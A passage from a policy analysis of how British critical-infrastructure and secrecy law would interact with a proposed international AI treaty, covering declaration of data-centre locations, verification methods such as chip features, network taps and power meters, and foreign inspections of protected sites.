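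Challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another of cheating, would need approval from an Executive Council. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so Britain would have no vote on an inspection of its own sites unless it later joined the Council. Article III of the proposed agreement requires the Council's members to agree on any new step. Unless another article made an exception, Washington or Beijing could block inspections on its own territory, which are the ones the other side would most want.

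#### Intelligence gathering and disablement

Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to keep spying on each other's AI programmes, and their draft supports this as a form of verification. Article V forbids parties from hiding chips to evade the rules. The commentary compares this to clauses in several arms-control treaties that forbid interfering with national technical means.

However, their definition of national technical means includes "cyber" and "signals" capabilities as well as satellites and thermal imaging. A satellite does nothing to a British data centre's computers, but a cyber operation may break into them, and the operator cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or stealing a model. The British bill would require the operator to keep intruders out. If a treaty also forbade interference with cyber collection, nobody could obey both rules, which would be a conflict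 even in Jenks's strict sense. A ban on hiding chips creates no such conflict. Negotiators could avoid the problem by protecting only methods that work from outside the network.

Under Article XII of the draft, other parties could take "Protective Actions" against a party that keeps breaking the agreement after diplomacy and sanctions. These might include disabling its chips. Chips consolidated in known places are easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage because the prospect of losing them should deter cheating. Their reasoning resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, the deterrence argument for keeping data centres vulnerable. Article V does not forbid blast walls or reinforced roofs, although these would make the threat less credible.

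Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that allows for disabling data centres, but they decided against requiring the centres to be kept away from cities. They reason that a data centre could probably be shut down without much collateral damage, and that companies already routinely build them near cities. They add that a different agreement might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities. Their first reason is fairly sound if someone cuts power only to the building, but weaker if the attacker uses explosives or the site shares a substation with a town.

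### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, examines how states could check compliance with a range of possible rules, without drafting a treaty. One such rule would require developers to test whether powerful models can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely. The paper draws on existing research and interviews with 18 experts.

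Their scope is also narrower, covering only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so as not to intrude on smaller projects. Two thousand chips need 2 to 4 MW, so verifying activities on this scale would involve a limited number of large buildings. In Britain most of these would already be on Ofcom's register, apart from private sites below 10 MW. But a thousand H100s at half speed would reach 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks, so a scheme limited to the largest and longest projects could miss runs that Scher and colleagues would ban.

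Any such scheme has to establish that declared work obeys the rules and that there is no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would make up for one another's failures.

Some chips already have security features that can block unapproved software from starting and protect data during processing. Stronger versions could record traces of a chip's computations for confidential analysis later. The building would hardly have to change, but its owner might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. The other party to an agreement would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer. For example, a Chinese inspector might reasonably doubt a record produced by an American chip.

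**Network taps.** The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data. Devices on the cables could intercept this traffic and check it against the work the company has declared. Experts from both sides would examine the devices beforehand. The company would have to reveal its network layout and let someone install equipment inside the network, but it could often keep its existing chips.

**Power meters and other sensors.** This layer would let inspectors check the computing a company declares against the power its chips use. Suppose a hall contains 1,000 H100s, which makes 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The company declares one training run. Inspectors repeat parts of it on a small computer that both sides trust, confirm that it is genuine, and estimate that the whole run took 400,000 chip-hours. If the power readings suggest that the chips were busy for 650,000 chip-hours,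 the company would have to account for the other 250,000. In that time, chips running at half their peak speed could perform about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, well into the range where Scher and colleagues would require approval. An annual figure for the whole site would be too coarse, so the meters would have to be close to the chips.

**Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.** The remaining three layers concern people more than equipment. Employees could report violations through a protected channel, and inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could collect information independently, as they do now. These methods can help find hidden sites as well as violations at known ones, and none requires access to the data halls. How well they work would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal or good at lying those people were.

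### How much each method asks of a building

Few of the treaty transparency methods in the table require publishing the locations of data centres or letting outsiders into them. The methods are listed roughly from least to most intrusive for the operator. The readiness assessments largely follow Baker and colleagues, except for the register and the resident inspectors, which come from Scher and colleagues' draft.

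| Method | What it needs from the site | Foreign visits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and open sources | A site that is visible from above | None | Usable now, as a supplement |
| Intelligence activities | No cooperation from the operator | None | In use; results uncertain |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Contact with staff | None to the data halls | Nearly ready; results uncertain |
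| Confidential register | Location, number and type of chips | To check the entries | Needs agreement, little new technology |
| Security features in chips | Suitable chips, possibly replacements | Probably some, to check the chips | Serious unsolved security problems |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measuring points near the chips; a trusted computer for checks | To install and check devices | Unsolved technical problems |
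| Network taps | Network layout and access to cables | To install and check devices | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Resident inspectors | Continuing access to chips, code and data | Permanent | Needs consent more than technology |

Floor plans and cameras would support several of these methods. Inspectors need a floor plan to know they have seen every hall, and a camera at the loading bay could show whether chips had left the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses cameras and seals at nuclear sites for a similar purpose.

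None of the methods in the table depends on public disclosure. Under the draft agreement, the register would go to the treaty body. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons under a classified agreement. Baker and colleagues prefer technologies that would let the other side check a claim without seeing the model, data or code behind it.

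The US-China dialogue places no requirements on data centres. An agreement that relied on intelligence and staff interviews would require little of the building but a good deal of the people who work there. One that used the sensors and taps described by Baker and colleagues would put foreign-approved equipment inside a limited number of large sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most intrusive, since it would apply to clusters of as few as 17 chips and give foreign officials a veto over what some of them compute.

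### How feasible the proposals are

Baker and colleagues say that much of the technology does not yet exist in a usable form. They expect that a determined state could circumvent the chip-based, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems include building enclosures that nobody can open undetected and recognising data that a company has designed to fool a partial re-run. They found a plausible approach to every obstacle they identified, but engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices. The paper had not been through formal peer review.

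Scher and colleagues want the treaty body to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips so that it could eventually carry out fewer inspections. Until then, it would rely on physical access. An agreement signed soon would therefore require more intrusive access to protected data centres than one signed after the mechanisms had been shown to work. Governments that want to keep foreign inspectors out of their data centres have a reason to fund the research.

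Both groups acknowledge that verification could leak secrets. Baker and colleagues also warn that it could slow innovation and concentrate power, especially if a device installed to check compliance could also switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a device for enforcement. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks under their draft, along with the loss of America's lead in AI and some risk of authoritarian abuse, because they consider an unrestricted race more dangerous.

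The draft's numerical limits may not last either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to remain as strict. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers, which the group considers impractical and wrong. They therefore propose restricting research into better training methods as well, which would extend verification beyond data centres to the work of thousands of individual researchers. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the draft to defend politically, but without it the requirements on data centres would soon lose much of their value.

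Scher and colleagues concede that governments currently lack the will to adopt their agreement. Baker and colleagues note that attitudes can change quickly after a shock, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also see a commercial motive for verification. If the United States could check how foreign customers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more from exports. That argument may appeal to an administration that dislikes international regulation, but the checks would still require meters or taps inside foreign data centres.

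For now, Scher and colleagues recommend proceeding in stages, as past arms-control agreements did, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. A confidential exchange of the locations of the largest data centres would be a natural early step. It would require no inspectors or new devices, but each government would have to be free to share information that its own infrastructure rules protect.

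## Declaring sites whose locations are protected information

The most direct argument that critical-infrastructure status conflicts with an AI treaty is about addresses. It has three premises:

1. The agreement requires each state to declare where its AI data centres are.
2. Critical-infrastructure law protects those locations.
3. The law protects them from the very states or treaty body that would receive the declaration.

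If all three hold, a state cannot obey both sets of rules, which is a conflict even in Jenks's strict sense. But all three must hold for the same piece of information. A law that protects the layout of Blyth's electrical plant does not stop a minister from declaring the site's coordinates.

### Whether an agreement would require locations

The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues depends on declared sites, but the US-China alert channel does not. Some of the schemes that Baker and colleagues describe also need declared locations, because nobody can install a power meter or a network tap in an unknown building. An agreement that relied on intelligence and staff interviews could do without a register.

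A state could also declare its sites without revealing them all at once. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a method for nuclear declarations in 2019 that negotiators could adapt. The state writes an entry for each site, uses a standard mathematical function to turn each entry into a short string of characters, or fingerprint, and hands over only the fingerprints. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the entry, and if the state later alters an entry, it will no longer match its fingerprint. As the parties come to trust each other, or as inspections fall due, the state reveals entries one by one and the other side checks them against the fingerprints.

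The state would have to add a long random number to each entry. Otherwise a rival could run the function on every data centre it already knew about and look for matches. The method also cannot show that a list is complete. A rival could challenge the state to produce an entry matching an undeclared site, but only after finding the site through its own intelligence. Locations would still become known eventually, but later and in smaller batches.

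### What British law keeps secret

The United Kingdom has no general rule that makes a data centre's location secret because the building is critical national infrastructure. The government names the sectors that have this status but does not publish a list of individual critical sites. It would probably refuse a request for such a list under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 24 exempts information that must be kept secret to safeguard national security, and section 38 exempts information whose release would endanger somebody's safety. Under both sections, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy.

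These exemptions allow an official to refuse a request, but they do not forbid the government from giving the same information to someone else. A minister could withhold the list from the journalist and still send it to a treaty body without breaching the Act.

The National Security Act 2023 prohibits disclosing protected information, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Information is protected if access to it is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be, to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Prosecutors must also show that the disclosure was linked to a foreign power and had a purpose that the accused knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to the country. A minister who declared the Blyth site under a treaty that the United Kingdom had ratified would almost certainly not be guilty, though an engineer who sold its electrical drawings to a foreign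 intelligence service could well be.

British planning law similarly distinguishes between a site and its defences. Planning inquiries normally hear evidence in public, but under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 a minister can restrict access to evidence about national security or the measures that protect a property, if making it public would be against the national interest. Details of a site's alarm system can therefore be withheld even though the position of its fence is public.

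### Protected information in Australia and the United States

The premise about legal protection is much closer to true in Australia. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the register of assets is not published, and anyone who obtains protected information under the Act and discloses it without authority faces up to two years in prison. The minister can also declare an asset critical in private, and the declaration's existence may itself be protected information. Since amendments passed in late 2024, protection has depended largely on the harm that disclosure could cause, which should make it easier to share harmless details.

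The Act lists the purposes for which officials may disclose protected information and the permitted recipients, who are mostly Australian ministers and agencies. An official who copied the register's entries into a treaty declaration without other legal authority could therefore commit an offence by doing what the treaty required. That would be a strict conflict, at least until Australia's parliament passed a law authorising the declaration.

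In the United States, protection depends on how the government obtained the information. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security details about its facilities' security that are not customarily public. If the department accepts them as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, it cannot release them under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials who knowingly disclose them without authority face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. Without the company's written consent, the government can use the material for little except protecting infrastructure and investigating crimes.

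The protection does not cover the same facts when the government obtains them in another way. If a company includes a data centre's coordinates in a voluntary report on its weak points, officials could not copy them from that report into a treaty declaration, but they could take them from a building permit or require the company to supply them under a different law.

President Biden's order of October 2023 used a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. It required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that was theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second for AI training. That takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, or half as many if one counts the chips' faster, less precise arithmetic. Companies could ask for confidential treatment under the 1950 act, but the act lets the president release such information after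 finding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order. For about fifteen months, companies had a duty to declare large clusters to the US government, and a president might have used the 1950 act to pass the declarations on.

### What is already public

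Large British data centres are hard to keep secret. The House of Commons Library names the Blyth campus in its briefing and notes that the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, so anyone trying to find the country's largest future sites knows where to start. Prospect's *Right infrastructure, right place* describes Slough as the second-largest data-centre campus in the world. Companies that rent out space advertise their addresses because customers need to visit.

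The public record sometimes contains more than a site's address. Microsoft recently withdrew from a planned £2 billion AI data centre at Loughton in Essex. According to Legal 500, the local network operator had reportedly warned the developer that adequate power might not be available until the early to mid-2030s. A foreign analyst could learn the site's location, cost, intended user and main weakness from this information.

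Since January 2026, data centre developers in England have been able to opt into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure projects, under which a minister decides the application. The Planning Inspectorate publishes these applications on its website, including land plans at a scale of at least 1:2,500, on which a centimetre represents no more than 25 metres. The environmental documents typically cover cooling plant, backup generators and their emissions. A developer that opts in therefore has to disclose the site's position far more precisely than a treaty declaration would.

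Once a site is running, its annual energy and water reports under the Data Centre Covenant may also reveal its operations. According to a summary by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026), "strategic" data centres should also report on efficiency, emissions, heat reuse and participation in flexibility services. In these services, large users cut or shift their demand when the grid is short of power. A data centre that often takes part is probably doing work that can wait, such as training, although it might instead have large batteries.

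Researchers can track the largest sites using satellite images. Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines these images with permits and company announcements to maintain a public database of frontier data centres. Its staff count and measure the cooling units on and around a building, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and infer how much computing equipment the site can run. The database launched in November 2025, starting with very large American sites. Epoch AI estimated that these held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide.

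The remaining 85% is a rough measure of what a full declaration could have added to this public record at the time. It overstates what rival governments would have learned, because they have better satellites and their own agents. It also includes capacity in smaller sites and rented halls, where the building reveals little about the computing inside. At Blyth, the most useful information in the declaration would be the number and type of chips. Planning documents describe a building's power and cooling, but the company may choose or replace the chips years after the public inquiry closes.

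Secrecy about a location also protects against only some attackers. Somebody planning to fly a drone into the cooling plant needs to know where it is, but cyber attackers don't. A participant in the discussion that Prospect covered said her company's systems face more than 600 million attempted cyber attacks a day worldwide. The National Cyber Security Centre has warned of AI tools that search internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls* (2026).

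### Why a list can be more sensitive than its entries

Governments may protect a list of sites even when each site is public, because the list can reveal how the sites are related. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that would itself qualify for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

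Suppose a country has ten large AI data centres, and local newspapers have written about all of them. Each article mentions the nearest substation. Only someone who compares the articles will notice that four sites, which together hold 60% of the country's AI chips, depend on the same substation. An attacker could then halt most of the country's AI work by attacking that substation instead of the data centres.

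An official list is also more complete and reliable than press reports, which is why the other parties want it and why a saboteur would too. An analyst working from newspapers cannot be sure whether a site opened on time, whether it holds chips or empty racks, or whether there are other sites that nobody has written about. A declaration that the government has to keep accurate settles all three questions.

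A separate provision of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulators to share their lists of registered digital and managed service providers with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to support its work, according to DSIT's policy paper *Information sharing* (2025). The paper does not mention a similar provision for data centres, although GCHQ could presumably obtain a list of them through the general rules.

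Negotiators can reduce the risk by dividing the list. One part might hold site codes and chip counts, and another the coordinates, with different people cleared to read each. The declaration could also omit grid connections, since a limit on computing does not depend on which substation supplies the power. But a competent analyst with only the coordinates could work out much of the withheld information from maps.

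### Whom Ofcom could tell

In Britain, the strongest legal obstacle to a declaration would be the rules on what regulators may do with the information they collect, which Clause 18 of the Bill would rewrite. According to DSIT, the clause would come into force two months after Royal Assent, whereas the data centre duties have to wait for secondary legislation. The limits on sharing could therefore apply before Ofcom had registered any data centres.

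Details of the Blyth site would go through several organisations before reaching a treaty body. The operator would first register with Ofcom, which could then pass the information to DSIT under clause 18. This clause creates a disclosure gateway between regulators and government departments for purposes that include evaluating the regime and developing policy on national security and data centres. The information would have to be relevant and proportionate to the purpose.

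Sending this information abroad would be harder. The clause restricts onward disclosure, and DSIT explains that information about an identifiable business can be disclosed for a purpose outside the regulations only with that business's consent. A declaration that gave Blyth's coordinates would identify its operator. Unless checking compliance with an AI treaty were a permitted purpose, the operator could withhold consent and keep the site out of any declaration that drew on Ofcom's records.

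MPs debated the clause in committee on 10 February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 18*, 2026). Ben Spencer, the shadow minister, said it would also let regulators share information with relevant overseas authorities for specified purposes. He objected to a government amendment that let regulators and other public authorities exchange information on "any other matter relating to cyber security and resilience", which he found remarkably broad. Kanishka Narayan replied that regulators must act reasonably and hold information from inspections securely. He did not want to define the wording more tightly because methods of attack vary so much.

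A government that wanted to declare its sites might try to use that breadth. It could argue that an agreement to prevent dangerous AI protects computer networks from AI-enabled attack or, more persuasively, that it serves national security, which is already among the clause's purposes. However, the amendment concerns exchanges with the bodies named in the clause, and Narayan's examples of these were British regulators for finance, civil nuclear power and space. It would be odd if a power meant to help Ofcom exchange information with the nuclear regulator also authorised regular reports to the Chinese government.

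Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, asked how the measures would work with different foreign nations "during these volatile times". Narayan did not name any countries in reply, but in October the government committed to limiting international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Telecompaper describes this as one of several new commitments made through the Bill. It links the amendment tabled on 19 October to a different commitment, on understanding AI incidents.

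The limit is harder to loosen if it is in the Act, because Parliament would have to change the law before Ofcom could share registration data more widely. If it is a ministerial undertaking or a line in guidance, a later minister could revise it, though this would cause some political damage.

In either form, the limit would exclude China from this route, along with many friendlier countries. The 30 EEA members, Switzerland and the four other Five Eyes countries make a permitted group of 35. Of the 18 G20 countries other than Britain, 12 are outside the group, including Japan and South Korea, both close partners of Britain with important chip industries.

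Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that Britain would use its G20 presidency next year to seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" on AI, IBTimes UK reported. He called for international safeguards that include developer transparency and independent oversight. The compact may never require disclosure of data centre locations, but if it did, British regulators could share their records with only a third of the other G20 countries.

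Like China, a treaty body does not fit within the October limit. The limit is defined by country, and an international organisation is not a country. A secretariat with offices in Geneva would not be a Swiss authority. Even if officials counted it as a partner in Switzerland, they would have to consider where it sent the information next. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives China a seat on the Executive Council and a role in inspections, so allowing sharing with the treaty body but not with China would achieve very little.

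MPs have considered writing other limits into the Bill. They voted 258 to 151 against a new clause requiring the government to keep a register of states that threaten British cyber security, according to a summary on MP Valerie Vaz's website. The register might have given ministers a basis for excluding named countries from information-sharing. MPs also voted 246 to 162 against an amendment to stop some sharing with overseas authorities for criminal prosecutions. Another proposal in the same debate on 16 June, reproduced by Westminster Brief, was for a review of the risks from operators that foreign states own or control. Such an operator could pass details of its own site to its owner without Ofcom's help.

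The premise about recipients therefore seems to hold for China and probably for a treaty body, but only for information obtained under the regulations. The government could still copy Blyth's coordinates from the planning application or ask the company to agree to the declaration. Parliament could also authorise the declaration in the statute implementing the treaty. These alternatives make the conflict fairly easy to avoid for large sites.

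### Sites below the register's thresholds

The Bill's thresholds, as Mondaq sets them out, are above the 16-chip limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, but how far above depends on how much power a chip needs. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, which is within the range assumed earlier.

| Rule | Threshold | H100 chips at the threshold | Multiple of 16 chips |
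|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 16 H100-equivalents (about 20 kW) | 16 | 1 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW | about 390 | 25 |
| UK Bill, most data centres | 1 MW | about 780 | 49 |
| UK Bill, owner-only data centres | 10 MW | about 7,800 | 490 |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^20 operations a second (about 130 MW) | about 101,000 | 6,300 |

A company could run a 9 MW data centre for its own use without having to register with Ofcom. At 10.2 kW per server, that is enough power for 882 servers holding 7,056 chips, about 440 times the number at which the draft agreement would require declaration and monitoring. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's ceiling for a training run, in a little over three days. The count is approximate because network switches and storage also need power, and servers seldom draw their maximum.

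Newer chips widen the gap, because more computing fits under a fixed megawatt threshold with each generation. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kW, and each chip does roughly 2.3 times the work of an H100. A single server therefore equals about 18 H100s and would need to be declared under the draft. The 9 MW data centre could hold about 5,000 B200s, equal to some 11,500 H100s, or more than 700 times the limit.

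The British state does not have the addresses of these smaller sites, so it does not have to choose between protecting and declaring them. To comply with an agreement as strict as the draft, it would need a new duty on owners to report their chips, and Parliament could attach to that duty whatever disclosure gateway the treaty required. The smallest clusters may therefore cause the least legal conflict, even though they are the hardest to find.

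### Declaring in confidence

Arms-control treaties have long let governments share information with each other without making it public. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026, the two governments exchanged detailed data on their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year. The treaty barred either side from publishing the coordinates and site diagrams it received unless both agreed. The United States regularly published total numbers of warheads and launchers, so the public could track compliance with the main limits without learning where all the weapons were.

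Under New START, the United States and Russia each gave the coordinates of their missile bases to the country most likely to use them for targeting. Both governments evidently judged that the other already knew where the bases were, and that confirming the locations was worth more than keeping them secret. The exchanges stopped after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A missile silo is built to withstand attack and a submarine leaves its base, but a data centre is a large, fragile building that stays where it is. An AI declaration might therefore need stricter handling than New START gave to the locations of missile bases.

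The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for privately owned sites, because many of the plants it covers belong to companies. It has 193 parties, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. Its Confidentiality Annex sets out how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body, must treat what states tell it:

- A state can designate the information it provides as confidential.
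- Staff see only what their work requires, and sign secrecy agreements that continue to bind them for five years after they leave.
- The organisation stores information, as far as verification allows, in a form that does not directly identify the plant concerned.
- The Director-General must investigate suspected breaches and can lift a staff member's immunity from prosecution.

The storage rule partly addresses the worry about compiled lists, since a thief who copied one file might find production figures without the plant's name. But parties still routinely receive one another's declarations and must protect them. With so many recipients, secrecy depends on the least careful party. Declarations would be easier to keep confidential under an AI agreement among a few states with large data centres than under one with near-universal membership.

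The treaty body can become a target for espionage. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network, and expelled them. A database of the world's AI data centres would be a target for intelligence services too. Governments could keep the most sensitive details at the sites and let inspectors read them there, so that a single break-in would not expose every party's information.

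### The dispute over European energy figures

Confidentiality can also put a government in breach of a different treaty. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centre owners and operators to publish their energy and water figures, except where the law protects trade secrets and confidentiality. In a more detailed regulation adopted in 2024, the European Commission declared the figures for individual data centres confidential on commercial grounds, so the public gets only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole.

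Legal scholars told Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, in April 2026 that this blanket rule probably breaches the Aarhus Convention. The convention, signed in 1998, gives the public a right to environmental information held by authorities. Authorities may protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in each case. A rule that makes every data centre's figures confidential in advance leaves them little room to do so. The convention also says that they should disclose information on emissions relevant to protecting the environment.

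The Commission's rule has some justification. A competitor could estimate a company's costs and spare capacity from its electricity use, much as the earlier calculation for a 500 MW site estimated how busy its chips were. Electricity consumption also differs from emissions, which mostly occur at the power station. But diesel generators and water abstraction affect people who live nearby, and they cannot learn about a particular site from a national total.

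An AI treaty's confidentiality clause would have a stronger legal basis. The Aarhus Convention has a separate exception for information whose disclosure would harm international relations, national defence or public security, and a declaration received in confidence from another state fits that exception well. Britain is a party to the convention and applies it through the Environmental Information Regulations 2004. When a request concerns emissions, those regulations remove several exceptions, including the one for commercial confidentiality, but keep the exception for international relations and national security.

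British officials would still have to justify withholding each piece of information requested. They could probably refuse to release a table of chip numbers by site. They would find it much harder to withhold the local data centre's water use from a resident of Blyth just because the figure also appeared in a declaration to a treaty body.

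## Admitting inspectors to protected sites

Another government has little reason to trust a declaration that the Blyth campus holds 190,000 chips until somebody checks it. In the simplest check, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections immediately, and that physical access can often make up for verification devices nobody has built yet. Operators of protected sites would worry about what else the inspectors saw.

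### What a visit would reveal

To check a limit on training, inspectors have to learn how many chips a site holds, what types they are, and roughly what work they are doing. On the way to the chips, inspectors would pass the guardhouse, other customers' locked cages and the room where the telecoms cables enter.

| Information | Whether inspectors need it | What protects it in Britain | How the host could limit exposure |
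|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Mostly contracts and commercial confidentiality | Let inspectors check a random sample |
| Type of workload | Yes, if the agreement limits training | Trade-secret law; secrecy law for some government work | Show logs or meter readings instead of code |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Rarely | Trade-secret law; the security duties in the Bill | Keep inspectors' storage devices out |
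| Building layout | Only the number and position of the halls | Official security guidance | Let inspectors read floor plans on site |
| Guard routines and alarms | No | Official guidance; the National Security Act 2023 in serious cases | Escort visitors; aim cameras at equipment |
| Customers' data | No | Data protection law and contracts | Keep AI chips in separate halls |
| Network structure | Only for network taps | The security duties in the Bill | Show only the AI cluster's cables |

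A supervised visit would breach few of these rules. The guidance on guards and fences is advisory, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require "appropriate and proportionate" security, which leaves room for escorted visitors. Most data centres already admit cooling engineers. Data protection law restricts what a hosting company does with its customers' personal data, but an inspector can walk past locked servers without seeing any of that data.

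Contracts are a more immediate obstacle. A company that rents out data centre space usually promises to keep outsiders away from a customer's equipment, and often cannot log in to that equipment itself. It could therefore show inspectors the outside of the cage around the equipment but not tell them what was running inside.

Model weights need the strictest protection, because a thief needs to steal them only once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. An operator that let visitors plug such a drive into its servers would probably breach its duty to manage security risks.

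Checking a declared chip count requires access to only a small share of the servers. At eight chips to a server, 190,000 chips fill about 24,000 servers. If 1% of the entries in the declaration are false, an inspector who checks 300 servers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99^300). The sample would not reveal an undeclared hall, so the inspector would still need a floor plan and a walk around the building.

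A camera that inspectors leave at a site can reveal more about the guards than a visit does. An inspector sees where a guard is standing that day, while months of footage from the loading bay show when shifts change and how long the door stays unattended. Similarly, a permanent power meter would record how often the grid supply fails and how well the backup generators perform.

The host can reduce these risks by aiming cameras at the servers and releasing meter readings after a delay. But a large site could finish a forbidden run within hours, so even a day's delay would be too long for the treaty body to stop the run.

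### Monitoring equipment and the power to bar suppliers

Monitoring equipment raises a further legal problem because British ministers may soon be able to order its removal. On 24 August 2026 the government tabled 64 amendments to the Bill to deal with risky suppliers, according to DCMS's *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). A minister could order an operator to stop using a supplier's products, or to remove, disable or modify those already installed.

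Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the powers would cover data centres, among other sectors. He compares them with the law ministers used to force Huawei equipment out of Britain's 5G networks. Under that law, ministers must first publicly designate a supplier as a security risk, which the amendments would not require.

The text that UK Parliament published on 26 August sets three conditions for an order:

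1. The operator must be in a class of companies that ministers have specified in regulations. Companies regulated under the NIS Regulations are eligible, and the operator at Blyth would be one.
2. The minister must consider that a risk to national security arises, or could arise, from the operator's use of another person's goods, services or facilities in connection with its network and information systems.
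3. The minister must consider the order necessary and its requirements proportionate.

A network tap designed partly in China and attached to the cables of a British AI cluster could easily meet the second condition, wherever its supplier is established. The main clause has no exemption for equipment that a treaty requires. The operator might argue that the treaty body, not the operator, "uses" the tap. That is a serious argument, though ministers could reply that the clause also lets them forbid an operator to install something. The clause would be harder to apply to a camera with its own power and data link, because the camera has little connection with the operator's systems.

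The secrecy provisions could cause more trouble than the ban. A minister could forbid the operator to reveal that an order existed, and could cite national security as grounds for not consulting the supplier. The treaty body would know only that its tap at Blyth had stopped working, which is also what it would see if the operator were hiding a training run.

Ministers would still have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, though not necessarily the supplier, as Martin notes. Foreign analysts could connect that notice with the tap that had stopped working. Ministers could also let the operator explain the fault to the treaty body if the government wanted to preserve the treaty.

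The power is discretionary, so it does not conflict with a treaty until a government uses it. A government that had just ratified a treaty would be unlikely to order the removal of devices installed under it, but a later government might, and any government would want to act if its engineers found a hidden transmitter in a tap.

DCMS expects operators to refer doubtful products to the government voluntarily, and the amendments would let ministers make referral compulsory. The operator at Blyth could therefore have a tap's design examined before installing it. The treaty would be safer with an explicit exemption for devices that both sides had vetted, especially if it also obliged the host to accept a replacement for any device that later failed a security check.

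All this depends on the Bill's August wording, and the Act may define the power differently. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the government said on 12 October it would explore strengthening parts of the Bill.

### Nuclear plants

Civil nuclear plants have been more heavily guarded than data centres for decades, and foreign inspectors visit them routinely. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, under an amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016, requires its parties to protect civil nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. It includes the principle that states should keep information confidential if unauthorised disclosure could compromise that protection. Many of these states also have safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear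 material is not diverted to weapons.

A treaty therefore provides for secrecy about guards and alarms at nuclear sites, while at British data centres that secrecy rests on official advice and domestic law. One might expect secrecy to conflict more with inspection at nuclear sites.

The Model Additional Protocol is a template, agreed in 1997, for agreements that give the IAEA wider access. Under the first paragraph of Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. But the arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

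The second paragraph lets the state tell the agency beforehand which places may need managed access, so the two sides can settle most disagreements before inspectors arrive. The third lets the state use managed access before the detailed arrangements enter into force.

A plant manager could therefore refuse to let inspectors photograph an alarm panel, because they can examine the storage drums without doing so. To keep them away from the drums, the manager would have to offer another way to establish what was inside. Guards also know whom to expect, because a state has three months to object to a newly appointed inspector and the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a visit under the protocol. The minimum is normally two hours for some places on a site where its inspectors are already working.

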